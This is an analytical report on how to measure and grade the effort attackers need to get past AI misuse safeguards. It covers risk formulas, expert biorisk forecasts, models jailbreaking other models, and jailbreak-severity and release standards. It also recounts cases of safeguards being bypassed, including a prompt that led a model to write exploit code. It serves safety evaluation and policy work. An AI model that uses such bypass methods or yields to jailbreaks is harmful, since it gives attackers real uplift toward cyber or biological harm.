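Suppose every attacker has at least $100, and the share with more than x dollars is 100/x. Of 1,000 attackers, 333 can afford to defeat a safeguard if doing so costs $300, but only about 7 can if it costs $14,000. These amounts are close to the modelled costs that Timm and colleagues gave for weaker and stronger models. But if 150 people split the $14,000 and each use costs another $5, each person pays about $98, which every attacker can afford, so the higher cost no longer reduces the number who can get through.

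The size of the reduction also depends on the assumed spread of budgets, which nobody has measured:

| Share of attackers with more than $x | Able at $300 | Able at $14,000 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(100/x) | 58% | 8.5% | 7-fold |
| 100/x | 33% | 0.7% | 47-fold |
| (100/x)² | 11% | 0.005% | 2,200-fold |

The forecast also assumes that rich attackers are no more dangerous than poor ones. Suppose instead that the harm people can do is proportional to their budget, and that nobody has more than $1 million. Under the 100/x rule, raising the cost from $300 to $14,000 still excludes nearly everyone who could pay before, but it prevents only about 47 percent of the harm, because the few people who can still pay are those who could do the most harm.

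### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to build such a forecast. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. This one measures effort in time and concerns a hypothetical developer and novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

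The developer pays a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each member takes. Banning testers' accounts would slow the experiment, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't try. The outcome is a curve E(r), the total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

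Let p(t) be the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to spend. The annual risk is

R = n · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Clymer and colleagues adjust p(t) for the safeguards by adding the evasion time:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q),

where Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day with an unprotected model. The safeguards leave novices with the same chance of success as before, but they reach it later. The uplift is the resulting risk minus the risk if there were no AI assistant at all.

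Suppose a novice who gets 60 answers from a model has a 10 percent chance of success, and a novice who gets fewer has no chance. Getting 60 answers takes three months with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds another three. If half of all attempts last at least three months but only a tenth last at least six months, the safeguards cut the average chance of success from 5 percent to 1 percent. If novices without AI would succeed 0.5 percent of the time, the safeguarded model still adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of success per attempt.

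The formula gives implausible results when safeguards are very strong. If evasion took a year and nobody persisted for 15 months, the chance of success with the safeguarded model would be zero. That is lower than the 0.5 percent for novices with no AI, which would imply that the assistant prevents harm. This result depends on novices continuing to struggle with the safeguards when they could give up and use a search engine. Taking the larger of the two chances at each point in time would fix this.

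The red team supplies only one of the risk model's seven inputs, E(r). Experts estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time that attackers will invest and their chance of success without AI. They also use tests of the AI model's capabilities to help estimate Q and the chance of success with an unprotected model. If n and D could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the risk estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, however carefully the developer timed the red team.

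Clymer and colleagues call the result "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They say that some of its assumptions are false, such as a fixed number of attempts per year, though a developer can make all of them cautious. They also acknowledge that the argument is hard to make where a few answers are enough to do serious harm, and that too many cautious assumptions could burden companies with false alarms.

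They argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, which seems right when the model's assumptions are stated. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which describes the same work, gives the practical reason: without some link to risk, a developer can't tell how a measurement of safeguards should affect a deployment decision.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

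For most of the other links, forecasters have to rely on experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters, who estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

The median specialist put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the estimate was 1.25 percent without new protections and 0.4 percent with them, so the protections removed about nine tenths of the increase from 0.3 percent.

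That can't all be attributed to AI safeguards, because the protections combined closed model weights and measures against jailbreaking with a legal duty on DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The published medians don't show how much each protection contributed, or how many hours or dollars the specialists assumed an attacker would need to defeat the safeguards.

Most of the same specialists expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

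Forecasters made the opposite mistake in a later study. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had leading models from mid-2025, including some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

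| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If uplift is close to zero, the effort needed for a jailbreak hardly matters. But the percentages correspond to only about five successes in one group and four in the other, too few to rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate. Models have also become far more capable since the trial. The UK AI Security Institute reported that AI greatly raised the odds of writing a feasible virus-recovery protocol, but the trial's result suggests that such a gain on paper may not carry over to the laboratory.

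The forecasters also did not expect harm to rise in proportion to skill. When asked to imagine a new trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, they increased their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. They disagreed widely about the present risk, with the middle half of estimates in the first survey running from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

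In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. The estimate uses six parameters, including how many people could make a virus, how many would try, and how often an attack would start an epidemic. In one scenario, AI enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. Without further protections, the estimated annual chance rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 0.15 to 13 percent for the higher figure. Eleven reviewers gave a median estimate of 0.6 percent for the same scenario.

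The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers could see Righetti's report. Even if a developer knew exactly how much a safeguard reduced the number of capable attackers, that reduction would apply to a starting figure that is uncertain by a factor of about 85.

### Models of cyber misuse

Cyberattacks are much more common than biological ones, so forecasters have more data on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models nine kinds of attack. The risk from each depends on the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, their chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk.

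No single factor explained most of the increase. AI allowed more attacks as well as better ones. This is a reason to doubt, at least for cybercrime, Clymer and colleagues' assumption that the number of attempts is fixed.

These estimates also rest on judgement. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method in which experts estimate how evidence such as a benchmark score should change each factor. A simulation then draws repeatedly from their estimates to produce a distribution for the total risk. In principle, the experts could also use the measured effort needed to jailbreak a model as evidence.

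A model from July 2026, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), makes the developer's choice of release explicit. For each route to harm i, it multiplies five quantities and adds up the results:

expected harm = Σ s_i · q_i · N_i · P_i · H_i.

Here s_i is the exposure from a given form of release, q_i the extra volume of attacks due to AI, N_i the usual number of opportunities, P_i the chance of success and H_i the harm per success. It also sorts attackers into five tiers, from unskilled bulk attackers to states. Attacker effort would presumably affect s_i or q_i, but estimating either from a dollar figure would again require knowing how much attackers in each tier can spend.

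### When attackers have better AI

All these models depend on S(b), the chance of defeating the safeguard on a given budget. This chance can change after testing because an attacker with the same money may get a better AI assistant. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by having language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings.

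Researchers removed the refusals from 22 open-weight models and used them as attackers against 29 target models, including some leading closed ones. They tested each attacker-target pair on 50 harmful requests. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of up to 25 tries worked, and kept the best result from four automated methods that imitate human persuasion.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. If a and t are the attacker's and target's scores as fractions, the capability gap is

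δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

For most targets, the attack success rate followed an S-shaped curve in δ. The median curve was

logit(success rate) = 1.73 δ − 0.79,

which gives these predictions:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 31% |
| 62% | 85% | 5% |
| 85% | 85% | 31% |
| 85% | 62% | 80% |

When a model scores 62 percent, attackers of its own level succeed against it 31 percent of the time. With a helper that scores 85 percent, attackers succeed 80 percent of the time, although the target has not changed. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open-weight model. In the budget example, if better help cut the cost of a jailbreak from $14,000 to $1,400, the share of attackers able to pay would rise from 0.7 to 7 percent.

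Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. They represent a person as an attacker who scores 89.8 percent on a multiple-choice test. This predicts a success rate of about 30 percent against a model that scores 90 percent and 11 percent against one that scores 95 percent, so the forecast changes a lot with a few points on a single test.

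The forecast also assumes that the person's ability stays fixed, but real attackers can use AI. If the AI helping attackers improves at the same pace as the targets, the gap between them and the predicted success rate both stay constant. The predicted rate then depends on how far the models available to attackers lag behind the best ones, and for cyberattacks that lag has been shrinking.

The evidence that more capable models are harder to jailbreak is mixed. Among the models Panfilov and colleagues attacked, capability accounted for 83 percent of the variation in vulnerability, but the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between the two in its public contest. One likely reason is that Panfilov and colleagues included some very weak models, and a trend across a wide range of ability can be hard to see among models that are all strong. They also excluded four early Llama models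 from the calculation because those models were much harder to break than their capability scores predicted.

So the curve is better evidence about attackers than about defences. Even for attackers, a benchmark score only approximates skill at persuasion. Attack success was most closely related to scores on the social-science questions, and a model trained specifically to jailbreak others could do better than expected from its general score.

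### Lessons from computer security

Computer scientists tried to turn effort into a forecast long before there were chatbots. Reliability engineers can estimate the chance that a machine will run for 1,000 hours without failing. In 1993, Littlewood and colleagues proposed in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that a security breach could be treated like a failure, with the attacker's effort taking the place of running time. In the simplest version, the chance that a system withstands effort e is

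exp(−e/m),

where m is the average effort to breach it. A system with an average of seven hours would have a 13 percent chance of falling in the first hour.

Littlewood and colleagues called the work "somewhat tentative" and listed questions to answer before anyone could rely on it. Effort was hard to define. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* notes that it would have to reflect the attacker's education, skill and experience as well as time.

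The group soon ran a pilot experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993). *Security intrusion process* (1997) reports on a later experiment in which undergraduates attacked a networked computer system while researchers recorded what they did. The results suggested that attackers go through three phases: learning, standard attacks and innovative attacks. Breaches in the learning phase should be rare and mostly due to luck.

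That doesn't fit the simple formula, which assumes every hour of effort is equally likely to succeed. It also means a short test by people new to a system can make the system look much stronger than it is. The same is probably true of AI safeguards, since a red team that stops while it is still learning how the filters behave has spent little time attacking them.

Records of real intrusions later showed that the time to a first intrusion had a heavier tail than the simple formula allows, so the average time could be a poor guide to any one system. Intruders also tended to breach a system faster if it had been breached before.

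The idea survived in measures such as mean time to compromise, modelled on the rating of safes by how long a burglar needs to open them. But attempts to quantify security had a poor record overall. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites Verendel's extensive survey of research up to 2008, which concluded that "quantified security is a weak hypothesis". AI testers have one advantage over those researchers, because they can repeat an attack on an identical copy of the target thousands of times at little cost. That improves the estimate of S(b), but not estimates of the number of attackers or their budgets.

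### Absolute forecasts, comparisons and early warnings

Measured effort can't currently support an absolute forecast, such as a number of deaths or attacks per year, because the other factors in the forecast are too uncertain. In biology, expert estimates of the baseline risk alone differ by a factor of hundreds. A very low measurement is still informative. If a jailbreak costs $58, nearly anyone who wants one can afford it, so a forecaster should assume that the safeguard stops almost nobody with the skill to look for one. A high measurement is much less informative, because someone may later find an easier attack.

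Comparisons between models are more reliable. If the same people would attack two models for the same purpose, n and D are the same for both and cancel out. If every kind of attacker needs more effort to defeat one safeguard than the other, that safeguard will stop at least as many of them, whatever their budgets. We can therefore trust the ranking but not the size of the difference, as the 7-fold and 2,200-fold reductions in the earlier example show.

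A model whose safeguards are easier to defeat isn't necessarily more dangerous, because it may also be less useful to an attacker. Ranking safeguards also requires comparable measurements, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models.

Measured effort is probably most useful as an early warning. A developer who keeps testing one model in the same way can notice when it becomes easier to break, without knowing how many attackers there are. Clymer and colleagues suggest that testers keep searching for jailbreaks after release, including on social media and black markets, and that the developer respond within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed its limit. When they simulated a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing, the risk took three months to cross the limit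 with their example settings.

That delay depends on the kind of harm. It exists because the simulated novices need months of help, and it would vanish for an attack that takes days. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak attracts no new attackers, which seems optimistic.

Luck can hide a real change in effort or make one appear where there is none, so a developer needs to repeat the search. If each search is equally likely to succeed at any moment, a tester who accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm needs about 26 searches before the change and 26 after to have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the average effort has halved. Detecting a tenfold drop takes only about three before and three after. Few developers could afford 52 expert searches per model, so expert searches will mostly reveal large drops, while cheap automated attacks can track smaller changes. Neither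 will detect a jailbreak that its discoverer keeps secret and the testers don't find themselves.

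## Standards that grade attacker effort

A standard for attacker effort needs a test that different people can repeat and a scale for reporting the result, but not a forecast of harm. Buyers, insurers or regulators can then decide what result to require. Makers of safes and other security products have worked this way for decades, and several groups proposed something similar for AI safeguards in 2025 and 2026.

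### Burglary ratings for safes

The American testing company UL, once called Underwriters Laboratories, rates a safe by how long it withstands attack by the company's own staff using a specified set of tools. A safe rated TL-15 holds out for 15 minutes against hand tools, drills and similar equipment. A TL-30 safe holds out for 30 minutes, and the testers may also use power saws and cutting wheels. TRTL-30 adds torches, and TXTL-60 adds explosives and extends the time to an hour. The clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe, so a real burglary could take much longer than the rating suggests.

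A safe's rated time means little without the list of tools used in the test. A TL-30 safe has withstood saws for half an hour, but the test does not include torches, and the safe might not last five minutes against one.

Breaking into a safe takes mostly physical effort, which each burglar has to repeat for each safe. Most of the effort in a jailbreak, by contrast, goes into working out what to type, so timing testers only while they send messages would miss most of it. Once one attacker has done that thinking, the next can skip it.

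### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls, takes more account of thinking. Laboratories try to break the product, and they score each successful attack by its "attack potential", which combines five kinds of effort. Suppose an expert needs three weeks, some restricted design documents and specialised equipment to extract the keys from an office encryption device:

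| Factor | This attack | Points | Range in the general table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 4 | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | 0 (layman) to 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents | 3 | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded secrets) |
| Opportunity | Moderately hard to get access | 4 | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult) |
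| Equipment | Specialised | 4 | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-built kinds) |
| **Total** | | **21** | |

An attack that scores 0 to 9 requires only basic potential. The next bands are enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). If no easier attack works, the device in the example resists attackers with moderate potential but not those with high potential. The result depends on the easiest attack, as does E, the least effort anyone would need.

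AI safeguards score poorly on this table. The UK AI Security Institute broke the newer system's biological safeguards in a little over seven hours. That attack earns 6 points for expertise and none for time, because it took less than a day. If the attacker needed only public knowledge, an ordinary computer and an account, the total would be 6, too low for any rating. Counting account bans as a moderate obstacle would raise the total to 10, just enough for the lowest rating. The ten-minute attack on the older system also earns no points for time, so the scores would not reflect most of the progress between the two systems.

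A longer search scores higher. The Institute's automated attack on Anthropic's filters took months to develop. One expert working for three months would score 16 points, in the moderate band, but that score measures the effort of developing the attack, not of using the finished software.

The smart card version of the scheme deals with part of this problem. Evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it with instructions, and add the two. They also distinguish an attack that takes less than an hour from one that takes most of a day. An AI version would need both features, although the combined score would still hide how little effort a jailbreak takes for its thousandth user.

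Any such table goes out of date as equipment gets cheaper and attacks become better known. For smart cards, a European group of laboratories, manufacturers and certification bodies meets regularly to share new attacks and revise the scoring. It publishes the table but keeps the detailed catalogue of attacks confidential. Certificates also expire, after at most five years under the European Union's scheme, which is reasonable for a chip but spans several generations of AI models.

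### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a draft from mid-2026, grades jailbreaks that somebody has already found. It is meant to let companies and governments describe how serious a jailbreak is in the same terms. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft the scale, which is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the software industry's 0-to-10 rating for security flaws.

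The grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes much effort and skill with language models | The model does most of the work |
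| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

On the last two axes, a jailbreak scores higher if it takes less effort. Discoverability corresponds roughly to the effort of obtaining a jailbreak, and ease of weaponisation to the effort of using one. Ease of weaponisation covers only skill with language models. Hacking skill belongs under capability gain, so a jailbreak that produces many candidate attacks, most of them useless, scores lower there because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones.

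The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Adding scores can produce an exponential scale if each point stands for multiplying the danger by some factor, because adding points is then the same as multiplying the factors, as most of the risk models do. A jailbreak with no capability gain multiplies the danger by zero, so Anthropic tells graders to stop there and assign CJS-0.

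Adding the axes also lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. A jailbreak that provides expert-level help but is known only to its discoverer can get the same total as a public one that provides modest help. Equal totals may fairly describe the danger at the time of scoring, but the first jailbreak becomes far more dangerous once it leaks. A CJS level therefore needs a date, and someone has to keep checking whether the jailbreak has leaked.

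### Why the score is a floor

Graders may raise the calculated level if they think it understates the real risk, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a narrow, unreliable jailbreak has still produced one terrible result, such as a new critical flaw in widely deployed software; the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak; or the jailbreak could become much worse when combined with another that is still open.

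This rule seems sensible because the developer is likely to do the grading and has an obvious interest in a low grade. Anthropic, for example, invites researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 for its own review. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that AI companies listen to outside testers but contest the severity of what they find. A floor stops a company from accepting the scores and then arguing for a lower level. The company can still dispute the scores themselves, most likely the one for capability gain, because a zero there ends the calculation.

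### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021 and exposed a huge number of systems. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. A jailbreak that gets a model to do the same thing today is graded CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

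Common Criteria and CJS scores both fall as tools improve. A lower Common Criteria score means the product has become easier to break, whereas a lower CJS score means the jailbreak matters less. A developer's CJS record can therefore improve because tools elsewhere have improved, even if its safeguards have not.

This is the right way to measure uplift for a single jailbreak, but it becomes awkward when the baseline includes other AI models, as it does in the example. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without working safeguards. An attacker gains nothing from either model that the other doesn't already provide, so a jailbreak of either one scores zero, even though the two models together may have made a dangerous skill available to everyone. An agreed baseline that excluded other models' failures would avoid this problem, but it would overstate how much good one company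 could do by fixing its own model.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by the leading AI developers, then proposed its own CVSS-style rating. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). These criteria closely resemble the first three of Anthropic's axes. 0din.ai's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, also inspired by CVSS, gives jailbreak methods a numeric score so that they can be ranked across models and topics.

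These standards all help in deciding how urgently to respond to a particular jailbreak, but a customer can't use them to determine how many jailbreaks a model has or how long it would take to find another.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards grades the model. To meet version 1.0, a developer must deploy "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards." With these in place, no known or readily discoverable jailbreak from a designated set may reliably produce help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The set consists of the 67 components from FAR.AI's leaderboard and their combinations. Of the components, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 disguise the content, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

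This is close to how UL tests a safe, by trying to break in with a stated list of tools. Leaving out adaptive attacks is like leaving the torch off that list. The omission is legitimate if everyone understands the label. Timm and colleagues state clearly that a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, while one that fails it certainly lacks state-of-the-art protection. They plan to add adaptive attacks in later versions.

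The standard has no equivalent of UL's 30 minutes. FAR.AI publishes an estimated cost to jailbreak each model, but the standard doesn't require that cost to exceed any amount. In practice, it seems to require that a search of FAR.AI's size find no universal jailbreak, with 75 percent success as the test of reliability. A search ten times as large would be a stricter test under the same wording, so a future version should state the search size.

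The argument for a low bar is that developers can meet it now. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the standard a shared floor made entirely of defences that other developers already run. The results support this, since the two strongest models and their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both fail the standard, which puts their developers behind what competitors had already released.

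A pass-or-fail result can hide real changes, though. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, an important improvement. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so it would fail with or without the improvement in biology.

Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. This is a fair criticism of the jailbreak counts, since FAR.AI's test doesn't check whether answers are accurate. But it is a weak defence of Gemini's failure to meet a minimum standard, because it would be surprising if all the expert's universal jailbreaks were harmless.

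A published list of tools also gives developers something to train against. Timm and colleagues partly welcome this, and suggest generating millions of combinations as training data. They write new versions of public jailbreaks that work in the same way, because companies tend to block the exact wording of the public ones. A developer that trains on such attacks may end up with a safer model, or with one that recognises little beyond the 67 components. The smart card catalogue is confidential, which reduces that danger but makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

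### Grading a deployment

The same model can be easy to jailbreak through one service and hard through another. A company may put strict filters on its public chatbot, looser ones on its API, and almost none on the version it gives to approved laboratories. GovAI therefore recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model. It also recommends reporting how easily people can bypass the safeguards, how well the model performs once they have, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests.

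A chatbot that refuses everything is impossible to jailbreak, so a standard that grades only attacker effort rewards excessive refusal. Safes and smart cards don't have quite this problem, because customers wouldn't buy a safe that didn't open for its owner.

GovAI also sketches "safeguard levels", which would combine the results for a whole deployment, including access controls and monitoring, into one grade. Each level would show which kinds of attacker the safeguards are adequate against, much as a Common Criteria rating shows that a product resists attackers up to a stated attack potential. This seems a better target than a single dollar figure, because attackers differ in more than money. Requirements would become stricter as a model provides more biological uplift, even within one tier of capability.

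The levels are still only an outline. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether good identity checks can compensate for a weak filter. If the grade were the sum of each safeguard's score, a deployment could score well while leaving attackers one easy route. Basing the grade on the easiest route, as the Common Criteria does, avoids this problem but requires testers to attack the safeguards together.

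The UK AI Security Institute's guidance, published in early 2025, sets out five steps for a developer: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to reassess them after release, and justify the conclusion that all this is enough. It doesn't prescribe how many hours or dollars an attack must take. The guidance can therefore apply to very different products, but a developer that sets itself an easy requirement can satisfy every step.

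### The resilience gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, introduced a simpler number for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. They test a system on a set of hazardous prompts, then test it again with publicly known jailbreaks applied to prompts from the same benchmark. The resilience gap is

resilience gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack,

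where the safe rate is the share of replies that do not violate the rules. The same automated judge scores both tests, so that a change of judge cannot cause the drop.

A system that gives safe replies 98 percent of the time normally and 80 percent under attack has a gap of 18 points. Another system that falls from 70 to 60 percent has a gap of only 10 points, yet it gives twice as many unsafe replies under attack. The gap alone is therefore a poor way to rank systems. Goel and colleagues also grade the safe rate under attack, which is more useful to someone worried about misuse. The gap is better for showing a developer how much of its model's good behaviour depends on users not attacking it.

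Both numbers come from a fixed set of attacks, so each is one point on a success-by-budget curve, not a direct measure of effort. There is no common pass mark, because Goel and colleagues suggest that each organisation decide before release the largest gap it will accept for each hazard. The October 2025 version was a draft, and a fuller one was planned for early 2026. The draft covered only open-weight models, reported results anonymously, and took its prompts from a practice set that developers can use, so it is useful for its method rather than its results.

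For current commercial models, Gray Swan's tracker is more informative. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, and the company keeps the test items private. In November 2026, the figure for chemical misuse was 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference is real, but it applies only to a single attempt.

### How the schemes compare

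| Scheme | What it grades | How it counts effort | Who tests | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL safe ratings | A model of safe | Minutes of work with stated tools | UL | Yes, for each rating |
| Common Criteria | A product | Points for five kinds of effort | Licensed laboratories | Yes, for each level |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | A jailbreak | Scores for ease of finding and using it | Developers or outside researchers find it, and Anthropic reviews reports on its own model | No, only levels of severity |
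| Minimal Standard | A model with its safeguards | Success of attacks built from 67 components, with cost reported separately | FAR.AI | Yes, but without a stated amount of effort |
| GovAI's safeguard levels | A deployment | Not settled | Developers would report against shared benchmarks | Not yet |
| UK guidance | A developer's case for its safeguards | The developer chooses | The developer, with or without outside testers | The developer sets it |
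| Resilience gap | A model or system | None, only the drop in safe replies under fixed attacks | MLCommons, or the organisation using the system | Each organisation sets it |

None of the AI schemes grades safeguards by bits of leaked information, and neither do the criteria Ferreira lists for the Frontier Model Forum's proposal. This is unsurprising, since timing an attack or counting its successes is much easier than estimating leakage.

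The AI schemes also lack the independence of the older ones. UL doesn't make safes, and a smart-card manufacturer can't certify its own chip. Under most of the AI proposals, the developer either does the testing or decides what counts as enough. FAR.AI is the clearest exception, but it can't make a company submit a model or fix one that fails.

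## Whether an effort threshold can decide a release

A measure of attacker effort becomes a release rule once someone with authority sets a threshold, so that a model is released only if defeating its safeguards would take a stated class of attacker at least that much effort.

The rule is incomplete until its author settles what counts as defeating the safeguards, which costs to include, and whether X is an average. The choice of an average matters more than it may seem. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find on average, and every dollar spent is equally likely to bring success. Then 63 percent of attackers will succeed before they have spent $10,000. To keep that share down to 5 percent, the average would have to be about $195,000. A more exact version of the rule is therefore to release only if, for every class of attacker c,

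P(C_c < X_c) ≤ α,

where C_c is what an attacker of that class spends before reaching a stated goal, X_c is the threshold for the class, and α is the share of attackers allowed to succeed for less. The crime publisher might require that at most 5 percent of readers with a free account could find a universal jailbreak within 20 hours.

### What frameworks and laws require now

Most leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how the company will test a model for severe risks and respond to them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Nine set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. They mostly describe how strong the safeguards must be in words rather than numbers. The first row of the table comes from Anthropic's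 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the other rows are based on passages that METR quotes.

| Framework or law | Required strength of safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, filters at least as robust as the company's first Constitutional Classifiers |
| OpenAI | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
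| Google DeepMind | Enough to reduce the added likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level |
| Microsoft | Enough to keep the model's risk level at medium |
| G42 | Enough to resist determined actors, sophisticated attempts or state-supported attempts, depending on the level |
| EU code of practice | "Sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", given how the developer releases the model |
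| California's SB 53 | No set strength, but large developers must publish how they apply safeguards and review whether they are adequate |

None of these passages gives a number of hours, queries or dollars. Numbers may exist elsewhere, since METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and OpenAI's framework has the company choose an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. The EU code requires measurable risk tiers but defines them mainly by what a model can do. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's safeguard guidelines approvingly but calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

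Anthropic's requirement comes closest to a numerical threshold, because testers can attack the old filters and measure how long they last. But the result depends on the type of attack. People needed thousands of hours for one full success against those filters, while an automated search later got past them for a few hundred dollars in running costs. A new filter could therefore match the old one and still be cheap to defeat.

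The same policy recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry. If a model could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons, even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. This standard specifies a class of attacker but gives no value for X.

Release decisions follow the same pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got past the model's refusals fell almost fivefold. OpenAI doesn't state what share would have been too high, or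 how much work an attacker would need to match the tests' results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra's robustness only by comparison with its predecessors.

### The Fable 5 episode

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

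On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

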